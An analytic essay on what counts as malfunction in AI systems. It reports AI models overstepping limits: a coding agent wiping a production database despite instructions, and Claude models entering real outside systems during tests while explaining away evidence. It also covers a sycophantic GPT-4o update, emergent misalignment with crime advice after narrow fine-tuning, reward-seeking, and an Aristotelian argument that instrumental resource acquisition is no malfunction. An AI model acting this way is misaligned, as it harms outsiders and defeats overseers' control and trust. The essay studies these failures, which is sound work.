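| Score well on tests that don't penalise wrong answers | Neither by that standard, though choosing it may be a design error |
| Answer factual questions | Dysfunction, if such answers are more common than users can justifiably expect |
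| Find real court decisions | Dysfunction on the same condition, and a design error if the tool never checks that cases exist |
| Write fiction | Neither, if the user wanted an imaginary case |

A design error can make the research tool dysfunctional compared with other research tools, though Floridi, Fresco and Primiero would say the tool has only a "design error".

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The correct answer is 1. Counting letters is difficult for language models because they receive text in fragments such as "EEP" rather than in letters. But DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly, which showed that a language model could avoid V3's mistake.

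## Who sets the functions of a general-purpose model in use?

A novelist and a lawyer can give the same model the same request and rightly judge the answer by different standards. The company that developed the model may never have thought about courtroom scenes or legal briefs. Often a separate deployer makes the model available to users. The developer, deployer and user can each affect what the system is supposed to do, and they may disagree.

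### What the developer publishes

Developers commonly publish a behaviour specification, which describes how the model should respond, and a usage policy, which restricts what customers may do with it. OpenAI calls its behaviour specification the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, instructions can come from OpenAI, users and deployers, the firms that build products on OpenAI's models (OpenAI calls them "developers"). A "Chain of Command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order of priority as OpenAI, then the deployer, then the user. Deployers and users can override many of the guidelines, but only within limits that OpenAI sets.

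If a deployer's system prompt restricts a chatbot to cooking and a user asks for help with a tax form, the chatbot should decline under this order, even if that disappoints the user. If the user asks for a recipe in verse and nobody has ruled out verse, the chatbot should write it in verse. OpenAI mostly decides whose wishes count, rather than choosing a specific function for the model as a designer does for a kettle.

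In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, the developer offers a very general use plan: describe a task in ordinary language, read the reply, and ask again if it isn't right. The matching function is equally general, namely to carry out permitted instructions. A model can fail at that even if nobody planned for the particular task, for example by answering a request for a 100-word summary with 1,000 words.

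OpenAI also states that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. By that standard, a reply that flatters someone to prolong the conversation is a failure, even if flattery is part of what keeps the model in service. Publishing this intention entitles users to expect replies that serve their interests, though it doesn't change the history of why the model was kept in service.

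### What the deployer adds

A deployer turns the general plan into a particular one. The firm with the dosage adviser tells nurses to enter the drug and the child's weight, read off the dose and give it. On the ICE theory this makes the firm a designer, even if it only wrote a system prompt and a web page. The firm also needs evidence that its plan works, and the model's good reputation for writing programs is not evidence that it will give the right doses for children.

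Suppose a firm advertises exact doses to nurses on its web page but uses the system prompt to limit the model to general information about medicines. Nurses see the page but not the prompt. When the model declines to name a dose, it is following its instructions, but the product isn't doing what the nurse was told it would do. It seems right to judge the product by the public claim, since that is how the nurse learned what it was for, and many laws also start from the purpose a provider states. The firm should look for the fault in the prompt.

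Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats the deployer's commitments as part of an AI system's identity. He describes a system by its "techno-function", a technical job of the form "to predict X using Y", and its "trustworthiness profile", which lists commitments such as keeping accuracy above 90 per cent. Two systems with the same techno-function are identical at a given time only if they have the same profile and meet it equally well.

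In one of Ferrario's examples, a company runs a general-knowledge assistant in one country and then deploys it in another, where the law restricts what it may say about history and politics. Engineers fine-tune the model on regional data, add content moderation and take on a new commitment to user safety. The chief executive calls the result another version of the same system. The engineers think it is a different system, and Ferrario's theory supports their view. If so, an answer could be correct in one country and a failure in the other, even though the two deployments share most of their technology.

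The theory is less convincing about systems that get worse. In a toy example, Ferrario gives a system a trustworthiness level of 1 if its accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is between 70 and 90 per cent, and 0 below that. If the accuracy of a hospital's fracture-detection tool slipped from 92 to 85 per cent, its level would fall from 1 to 0.5 and it would no longer be the same system. The hospital could not complain that the tool it bought had become faulty, because strictly it would have a different tool. This is awkward in the same way as denying that a seized engine is an engine. The list of commitments is still useful without the theory of identity, because it states, in a form someone can check, what a copy ought to do.

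### Is every prompt a new use plan?

Most prompts follow an existing plan for using the model. Someone who asks a chatbot for a wedding speech is following a plan that many people share, and the prompt only fills in the names and the jokes. Similarly, a train passenger doesn't invent a new way of using trains by choosing a destination.

Sometimes a user devises a new use. A beekeeper might give a chatbot a daily log of her hive's weight and temperature and ask when the bees will swarm. If she has no reason to think it can predict this, and tells nobody about the idea, then under the ICE theory she can't ascribe the function of predicting swarms to it. A wrong forecast is then no more a malfunction than the pebble's failure to hold down paper. If she checks the forecasts over several summers, finds them reliable and explains her method to other beekeepers, they can all ascribe the function,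 although nobody has altered the model.

A developer might advertise that its model can do almost anything. This does not give the model every function, because such a broad claim is weak evidence that the model has any particular one, such as forecasting for beekeepers. But the developer can't then dismiss forecasting as an accidental use, as a telephone maker could dismiss using a phone to hold a door open. A beekeeper who gets bad forecasts may therefore have a fair complaint about the advertisement even if she can't show that the model is dysfunctional, much like the buyer of a remedy that could never have worked.

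The model's own replies encourage new uses too. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that a general-purpose model will attempt any task that someone can describe in words, so a new application takes only a prompt. A chatbot that gives a date for the swarm, with three reasons, looks suited to forecasting. If the developer could have made the model reply that it had no basis for a forecast, the confident date is a failure at answering questions, whether or not forecasting is one of the model's functions.

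### How an odd use becomes a feature

Buda and colleagues have a theory of how unplanned uses come to count as correct or incorrect. Their "user-level" theory, which draws on the ICE theory, treats everyone who makes demands on a system as a user, including designers, programmers, owners and policy makers as well as the people at the keyboard. The specification collects all these demands, so the designer's intentions no longer automatically prevail. A new use can pass through four stages:

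- *Idiosyncratic use*: someone uses the product in a way that the specification neither includes nor excludes.
- *Innovative use*: other people take up the idea.
- *Expert redesign*: skilled users develop new techniques for it.
- *Product design*: the original designer either accepts the use as part of the specification or changes the product to prevent it.

Their main example is Tatsuo Horiuchi, who took up painting when he retired in 2000. He didn't want to pay for brushes or a graphics program, and he found the Paint program on his computer hard to use. So he used Excel, which is meant for tables and calculations, drawing shapes with its line tool and filling them with colour. Other artists developed their own techniques, and Excel's developers eventually released better drawing tools and promoted them for making art.

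In the same year Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila who couldn't afford an internet connection, wrote a virus to steal passwords. It spread through emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and affected about 10 per cent of internet-connected computers. Other people produced more than 25 variants. This time the designer blocked macros (small programs inside documents) that came from the internet unless the user chose to run them.

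A theory based strictly on the designer's specification treats both cases as misuse, because the specification provides for neither. To separate them, Buda and colleagues say that an artefact displays a *pragmatic miscomputation* when it lets someone carry out a function that arose from an idiosyncratic use and that the specification explicitly disallows. Painting in Excel doesn't qualify, because the specification never disallowed it.

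### Forbidden requests and unforeseen ones

The definition gives sensible results for many harmful requests. Suppose a developer specifies that its model should refuse to write messages that trick people out of their passwords. A criminal presents the request as a training exercise, and the model writes the message. This is a pragmatic miscomputation even though the criminal got what he asked for, because the developer's rule takes priority over his wishes and exists to protect other people. The beekeeper's forecasts are not a miscomputation, since no rule forbids them.

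Harmful uses that nobody foresaw are harder to classify. When the first "ILOVEYOU" email arrived, the specification did not yet exclude what the virus did, so on this definition the software that ran it was not miscomputing. Because policy makers count as users, a developer can't avoid a finding of miscomputation by forbidding nothing if the law already forbids the use. But a harm that no one has thought to prohibit still falls outside the definition. It is better to call the missing safeguard a design error than to wait for someone to prohibit the harm.

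The definition is also too broad. Suppose a spreadsheet's terms of use forbid fraud, and an accountant uses it to falsify a company's figures. The spreadsheet allowed a forbidden use, but nobody would say it malfunctioned. The definition doesn't separate rules for people from rules for how the product should behave. The usage policy against fraud is a rule for people, and the accountant broke it. But if a model's specification requires it to refuse to write fake invoices and it writes them anyway, the model has malfunctioned.

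Buda and colleagues add two definitions for trained systems. In an *implementation miscomputation*, some part of the system carries out the designer's intentions badly. In an *instruction miscomputation*, the output conflicts with the user's instructions or with what the user knows. Taken literally, the definitions make any response to the criminal's request a miscomputation, since writing the message is a pragmatic miscomputation and refusing is an instruction miscomputation. An order of priority like OpenAI's removes the conflict, because the output is no longer judged against an instruction that a higher rule forbids.

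They tested Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's model DALL-E 3, so the developer, deployer and user were all different parties. Requests for "a person holding a spoon" or "a person holding a fork" produced realistic pictures of varied people, but requests for a person holding a knife produced male cartoon characters, one of them a tomato, holding wooden spoons. Results were similar across 64 tests between August 2024 and May 2025. They suspect that automatic measures against violent or biased pictures were responsible, because adding "in the kitchen" to the knife request produced realistic and accurate images.

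Buda and colleagues count the cartoons as failures of both implementation and instruction. That judgment seems right even if the companies were entitled to block pictures of knives. The kitchen pictures suggest that they had no such rule, only a safeguard against violence that was also triggered by a harmless request. If they had banned knives, a picture of a tomato with a spoon would not have made the ban clear to the user.

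### What counts as working?

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complained that debates about the ethics of AI often took for granted that the products worked. They found it hard to define "working" precisely. Fitness for the intended use is not enough, because some intended uses are impossible. Matching the seller's claims is not enough either, because a seller can promise too little to solve the buyer's problem. Meeting everyone's expectations is too broad, since people also expect products to be fair and to respect their privacy. These three definitions roughly correspond to letting the designer, the seller or the people affected set the function.

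They therefore classified failures instead. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm and sorted them into four classes.

| Class | One of their cases |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to predict from a face whether someone was a criminal. |
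| Engineering failures | Idaho built a formula to limit disabled people's Medicaid assistance, after discarding two-thirds of its records because of errors. |
| Failures after deployment | Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches. |
| Failures of communication | Amazon sold police a face-matching service with a default setting that it later said was too low for police work. |

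The Amazon case shows how a developer's account of a system's function can fail to reach its users. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare members of Congress with police photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 per cent. But its own promotional material had used 80 or 85 per cent, and at least one police customer said it hadn't known it needed to change the setting. If Amazon offered the service for police work with the lower setting, the false matches are failures of that product, even if the software would do well at 99 per cent.

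The Las Vegas case is less clear because Baker's definition of malfunction requires a competent operator, and an officer who submits an unsuitable photograph arguably isn't one. Raji and colleagues reply that designers can build in instructions, warnings and error messages, and that a system without them does not function properly. This is fair when the misuse is easy to foresee, as submitting a blurred photograph surely is.

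### The output and the job

Many of these products produced the right sort of output, but the problem was what people used it for. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's tasks, such as classifying applications, from the goals they serve, such as approving mortgages. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops this idea with two terms from the philosophy of technology. An artefact's *effect function* is the effect people want from its behaviour, and its *purpose function* is the state of affairs that effect should contribute to. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to turn screws, and its purpose function may be to hang a painting.

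The comparison with medicine comes from drug development. A molecule treats a disease only at certain doses, in certain patients and with certain other treatments, so researchers have to find those conditions as well as the molecule. Ratti and Zuchowski want similar information about AI systems: the conditions in which a system is reliable, how well it performs, and what it is for. They describe three ways in which effect and purpose come apart:

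- *The purpose has no sound basis.* Software may classify faces consistently, but theories of crime give no support to finding criminals that way.
- *The effect doesn't suit the field that is to use it.* One system appeared to identify 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes, with an accuracy of 95 to 100 per cent. Some of the microbes were known only from extreme environments outside the human body, and a later study invalidated the result.
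- *The effect can't serve the purpose.* A system for assessing pneumonia patients ranked people with asthma as unlikely to die.

The pneumonia system had learned from hospitals where asthma patients received intensive treatment, which lowered their death rate. It predicted reasonably well what happened to patients under that treatment. But the doctors wanted to decide who needed treatment most, which required knowing the risk without it. The system could therefore perform its effect function and still be dangerous to use for its intended purpose.

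One team can check whether a purpose-built system's effect fits its purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model can test whether it summarises well, but the deployer or user decides what a summary is for, and so is often the only one who can check whether it serves that purpose. Ratti and Zuchowski add that reliability doesn't automatically carry over from one purpose to another, so a tool that is good enough to inform a doctor's decision may not be good enough to determine it.

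### Outputs with no answer key

Relins and Birks think general-purpose models raise a deeper problem, which they illustrate with policing. The developers of a face-matching system define a correct answer before they train it, because each pair of photographs either shows the same person or doesn't. They can then measure how often the system errs, and for whom. But nobody defines in advance what a correct summary of a witness statement is. A summary may contain only true sentences and still mislead by leaving out that the witness had no clear view of the attacker. Different officers may also need different things from the summary.

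Programming has some of the same problem, even though software can check the result. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which programs written by AI models passed automated tests but were often still unfit for use. They conclude that the police should stop using general-purpose models operationally until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for particular police tasks. They would prefer a purpose-built tool wherever one could do the job.

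Their argument still allows for faulty summaries. No reasonable officer would accept a summary that names the victim as the suspect, even if the boundary between good and mediocre summaries is blurred. But the blurred boundary makes dysfunction hard to establish, because nobody has settled how good a summary officers can justifiably expect. A police force could set a standard for one kind of summary by listing what it must include, but each new use would need its own standard.

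The use can also change after the model has finished. Relins and Birks imagine an officer who has a model summarise an incident report to save time. A supervisor later reads the summary to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The supervisor has changed what the summary is used for without writing a prompt, and an omission that was harmless in a filing note may now leave someone in danger.

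Relins and Birks doubt that human review solves this. To find out what a summary has left out, a reviewer has to read the original, which is the work the model was meant to save. Quicker checks, such as looking up a quotation or a date, don't reveal omissions.

They also insist that the rules should follow "the model, not the wrapper", because a specialised product still has the weaknesses of the general model inside it. This is compatible with Ferrario's emphasis on the deployed system, because the two views answer different questions. A deployer can give a dosage adviser a narrow function without removing the model's tendency to produce fluent mistakes. A hospital can use that function to determine what counts as failure, and its knowledge of the model to decide which failures to look for.

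### Whom the public holds responsible

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, nearly all in August 2025. Each participant imagined using a fictional chatbot called Waso in one of 24 situations. Some read only about the use and had to suggest what might go wrong, while others also read about a failure.

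Among those who had to suggest a failure, 27.8 per cent mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7 per cent mentioned invented information. Few mentioned problems that a user can't see in an answer, such as how companies collect their data. People who read about a failure tended to think misuse, such as students having Waso write their essays, was more likely than other kinds of failure.

Participants' worries depended more on the use than on the type of error. Waso failed at common-sense reasoning in two of the situations. It told someone preparing a quiz that no African country begins with K, and it gave someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy a recipe containing nuts. Participants worried about false beliefs in the first case and physical injury in the second.

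When the researchers asked who should address the potential harms of such AI, 48.9 per cent named governments and regulators, 46.7 per cent AI companies and 11.6 per cent the people who use it. Participants could name several parties, and 29.5 per cent thought the work should be shared. The question was about preventing or dealing with harm, so the answers don't show whom people would blame for a particular wrong dose. The figure for AI companies doesn't separate developers from deployers. The participants also don't represent the general public, since 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a survey by the Pew Research Center.

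Before the survey, eight experts checked which type of failure each situation illustrated. They found "unanticipated use" especially hard to apply. In one situation, a college instructor uploads students' essays and asks Waso whether AI wrote them. One expert thought of Waso as a general-purpose model and wasn't sure when any use of such a model could count as unanticipated. Waso's description covered only generating text and images in response to queries, and didn't specify whether it could be used to detect AI writing.

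## What do experiments and deployments show when a model succeeds at one function and fails at another?

Asking a chatbot about a headache is a foreseeable use. One in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to a survey cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the paper's experiment to test whether the advice helps.

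### Medical advice from a capable model

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK, who had to choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

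When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming conditions. The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so it doesn't show how well current models would do.

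The transcripts help to show where things went wrong.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the information the model needed, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. But even when a model named a relevant condition, the participant often didn't include it in the final answer. Relevant conditions came up in about 69 per cent of conversations, roughly twice as often as in the participants' answers.

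A medical assistant for the general public has to work for people who don't know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason. The participants' lack of medical knowledge therefore shouldn't rule out a malfunction, even though Baker's definition requires a competent operator. The participants also had little to help them choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these were relevant. The participants' own lists were only slightly better, with 38.7 per cent of conditions relevant.

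The model was clearly at fault for some failures. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is dangerous bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

To locate the fault, the researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did. The models could therefore be quite effective with a patient who communicated in the way they handled best. The combined system of person and model seems to have been dysfunctional as a medical assistant for the public, since an ordinary web search did the job at least as well. The same models were much better at naming conditions from a complete written description.

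The causal-role account fits this result because it defines a part's function relative to a task. The models contributed a lot to interpreting a complete description and little to helping a layperson. But the account doesn't determine which task the models ought to serve. The designer's intention does, at least for the assistant the researchers set up, which was meant to help people assess the scenarios and failed to.

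Models that answered over 80 per cent of the relevant exam questions correctly sometimes had users who were right less than 20 per cent of the time. The ICE theory requires evidence for ascribing a function, and someone who knows this result can no longer use exam results alone to justify ascribing the function of helping the public. On the etiological theory, whether the models malfunctioned depends on facts about training that the experiment didn't examine. If training mostly favoured good answers to complete questions, a vague message from a worried patient may lie outside the conditions in which the model is supposed to work.

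### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to endorse harmful ideas, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The following week, it announced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had withdrawn the update because it was "overly flattering or agreeable".

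OpenAI later said that its tests of the updated model's behaviour had generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, and the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too low would be faulty even if it did well in user tests, because people buy scales to find out what they weigh. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound similarly wants an accurate answer, so unearned praise is a wrong answer and a sign of dysfunction. A chatbot that gives a good recipe but adds three compliments is closer to misfunction. The earlier version, which OpenAI went back to, shows that the company could have avoided the flattery.

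The case is awkward for the etiological account. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape the model and gave too much weight to short-term feedback. If users rewarded flattery and training strengthened it for that reason, flattery was one of the updated model's functions. But OpenAI then withdrew that version because it flattered people. Flattery therefore counts as a function if the relevant history ends on the day of release, but the withdrawal counts against this if it is included. The persistence theory counts more directly against flattery being a function, since flattery did not help this version persist.

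Theories based on designers' intentions handle this case more easily. OpenAI did not intend to produce empty praise, so the update failed by its designers' standard even though it pleased its first users. The ICE theory leads to the same conclusion, provided that users had good reason to expect useful replies. Floridi and colleagues would call this a design error, because every copy of the update had the same tendency.

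OpenAI added that a single default personality can't suit all of ChatGPT's users, then 500 million a week, and promised them more control over it. Letting users choose makes sense for tone, but a user who chooses a warm and encouraging chatbot has not asked it to approve of a dangerous plan.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Fine-tuning a model for one job can also change how it does others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help containing code with security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answers unrelated to programming, which the researchers called "emergent misalignment". Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent of answers to a broader set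 of 48.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that training on bad advice about other subjects also caused it. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, they asked it for ten quick ways to make money, and its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding a model for wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect.

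On a strict etiological account, the model trained on flawed code is supposed to write flawed code, and it succeeds. No fine-tuning example rewarded its advice to commit crimes, so that advice seems to be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. But a by-product can still be harmful, and someone who uses the model as a general assistant can justifiably expect better.

Wang and colleagues separated a model's internal activity into many patterns and compared these patterns before and after fine-tuning. Strengthening one of them, which they called a "toxic persona", produced misaligned answers in ordinary GPT-4o, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

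In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied such patterns in four other models. Strengthening individual patterns could make as many as 62 per cent of an ordinary model's answers misaligned. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to the patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

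Suppose such a pattern helped the model predict what villains say in stories. On an etiological account, its function is then to track villains, and it may still do this well when a novelist needs a villain's speech. After the fine-tuning, however, it also affects answers to people who want honest advice. The pattern would cause the failure without being broken, much as the part that sped up Ko's robot was not necessarily faulty. The fault would lie in how fine-tuning had changed when the pattern becomes active.

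One can also describe the fine-tuned model as misfunctioning, since it does the narrow task it learned but has an unwanted effect on other answers. That requires the effect to be avoidable. The evidence suggests that it often is:

- Betley and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the flawed code as material for a security course.
- Wang and colleagues suppressed it completely by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmless examples.
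- In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed ordinary chat data into the training of six models. Only one then showed significant emergent misalignment, in 18 per cent of its answers.

These remedies don't show that the side effect is avoidable unless the model can still do the job it was fine-tuned for. Nadaf reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero by removing a small group of internal patterns throughout fine-tuning, but this also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Presenting the flawed code as teaching material didn't help in Nadaf's own tests of free answers, which used a smaller model than GPT-4o, so that remedy may not work for every model.

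The same narrow fine-tuning also affects answers to some questions much more than others, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). A developer might therefore miss the problem after checking only a few answers, and would miss it after checking only the code.

Researchers now make misaligned models on purpose in order to study them, and for such a model, giving decent advice can count as a failure. *Activation Oracles* tested whether another model could detect misalignment, but five of the six models made for the test showed barely any, which made them poor test specimens.

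*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that Carrara and Vermaas compare artefacts as members of one kind only if people designed them for the same technical function. On this view, different standards apply to a research specimen and a public assistant, even though they may share an architecture and most of their training. If someone released the specimen as a public assistant, its advice to rob a bank would be a failure.

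### Is misalignment a kind of malfunction?

AI researchers generally call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what people want from it, though they disagree about whose wishes count. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats misalignment as one kind of malfunction, and uses "pure malfunction" for cases where a system stops working as intended without being misaligned. An AI dosage adviser that misplaces a decimal point would be an example.

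This classification suits theories based on designers' intentions. If a system is supposed to do what its designers want, behaviour that conflicts with their wishes is a failure. On an etiological account, however, a misaligned system may be doing what training favoured. The flattering version of GPT-4o, judged only by the ratings that shaped it, was misaligned but not malfunctioning. Models that researchers deliberately made misaligned are not malfunctioning either, because they behave as their designers intended.

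One difference between misalignment and ordinary incompetence is that a misaligned model may still be able to behave well. Two hundred examples are too few to teach GPT-4o ethics from scratch, so Wang and colleagues presumably restored a tendency the model already had. Jansen's definition of having a malfunction covers both problems, because a model that could give honest advice but regularly doesn't lacks the disposition to give it, and so does a model that doesn't know the answer.

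In practice, misalignment can be hard to tell apart from a failure to keep track of instructions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* mentions a coding system that wiped a company's whole production database after being explicitly told not to make any changes. Either problem could explain this. The company has the same complaint in both cases, but how to fix the system depends on which one occurred.

### A skill removed on purpose

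In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately made a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and modify it. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning tasks, but tried to keep its general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company did not want to release open weights that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

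*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) compares two versions of the model. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent. On a test of AI programming agents, the released version scored 65.7 per cent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. The cuts clearly didn't ruin its programming, but the comparison with Claude doesn't show whether they weakened it slightly.

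The lower hacking score is not a malfunction, because the model's designers chose to make hacking harder for it, just as the designers of a child-resistant lighter chose to make it hard for a child to light.

If Moonshot had instead wanted the model to be as good as possible at finding software flaws, and the model had lost the same 9.5 points because someone accidentally deleted part of the training data, the weights and scores could be the same. On a theory based on intention, the model would then be defective, or at least have a design error. On the causal-role account, the two cases don't differ, because the model can do the same things in both. On the etiological account, they differ only if the account includes Moonshot's reasons for preparing the data as it did, since gradient descent would have worked the same way on the same data.

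Arguably, the problem is the skill that remains. The released model solved 81 per cent of the hacking tasks, compared with 33.3 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3. That would be a serious failure if Moonshot had promised a model that couldn't help criminals break into computers. Its actual aim was much narrower, and by that standard the cuts worked, because they kept the model from surpassing DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 per cent on the same test.

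Removing a skill affects legitimate users too. Moonshot pointed out that open models can help organisations inspect their own software, and finding a flaw to fix it requires many of the same abilities as finding one to exploit. If a security firm builds an inspection service on K3.1 Pro and the service misses flaws that similar services find, the service is dysfunctional. But Moonshot announced the cuts, so the firm can't reasonably complain that the model lacks the full skill. On the ICE theory, the firm is responsible for showing that its plan works. If Moonshot had concealed the cuts and recommended the model for security work, the firm would have a much stronger complaint.

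### Tests that reached outside systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an error in the test set-up had connected them to it.

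One interpretation is that the models correctly pursued a badly set goal. They kept to the exercise throughout, and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. In July, Anthropic had described the exercises as open-ended, with no required method, and at first it considered the incidents closer to operational failures. Under this interpretation, the models still performed their function, and the people who set up the exercises should have limited what the models could do.

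Whether the mower is also faulty depends on whether mowers of that type should stop at a boundary. Anthropic changed its view after it replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the systems were simulated. When Anthropic made it clearer that they were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning they tended to explain away inconvenient evidence and to continue even when their actions could cause harm.

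The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised this. Clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm, so a badly set goal explains this case better than it explains the Mythos 5 incident. A third model stopped when it recognised that the systems were real, though in most replays it carried on.

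*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes failing to achieve an intended function from achieving it in an unintended way, and treats both as functional failures. A model that enters outside systems to solve an exercise is at least trying to achieve its function in an unintended way. In Floridi and colleagues' terms, the harm to outsiders is a misfunction if it was avoidable, because the model should do the exercise without harming them, even though the instructions didn't say so.

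Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see how newer models would behave. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the software running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was in some way fake. But all the models faced the same kind of simulation, so the large differences between them suggest that much of the harmful behaviour was avoidable.

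There is also evidence of a design error in training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that it couldn't complete legitimately, and it earned a reward on them only if it accepted failure. The company released the other version because employees found it much more usable and the measured difference in alignment was small. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. As with the GPT-4o update, people preferred the version before they had seen its worst tendency.

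The incidents therefore involved both an error in the test set-up and a fault in at least one of the models. The error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that the systems were real. Continuing also went against its designers' intentions, which supports calling it a fault, because Anthropic wanted its models to behave properly even when other protections failed.

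Baker's definition is harder to apply here, because it requires conditions that the makers designed the artefact for. Nobody had designed the exercise for the open internet, but Anthropic does design Claude for tasks that involve it. A causal-role analysis can explain how each action contributed to the exercise without classifying any of them as a fault. On the ICE theory, the testers had good reason to expect an isolated exercise, so the set-up did not meet a justified expectation, however one judges the model.

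Whether the behaviour counts as a malfunction on the etiological account depends on its cause, which Anthropic has not established. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks taught the models to earn rewards by getting around rules. If so, the models may have been doing what training favoured when they pushed past obstacles. But the milder biased reasoning that Anthropic found did not become more common during training, which counts against the idea that training consistently rewarded it.

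### An Aristotelian defence

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, gives a general reason to doubt that behaviour of this kind is a failure. An instrumental goal is one that helps to achieve another goal. AI researchers worry that capable systems with very different final goals could seek the same means, such as more resources, more power or protection from being switched off.

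Fourie begins with Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, while a bed is for sleeping on only because people impose that end on the wood. Aristotle used the term "hypothetical necessity" for the way an end makes certain means necessary. A house requires bricks and beams, for example, but the existence of bricks doesn't make it necessary to build a house.

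An AI system has goals at several levels. Its training may reward long-term planning, while the firm that deploys it gives it a project and limited resources. The system may then need more resources to complete the project, even if nobody told it to acquire them. Fourie describes this as the ordinary operation of hypothetical necessity, in which a goal makes the means to it necessary, and writes that it "is not a malfunction".

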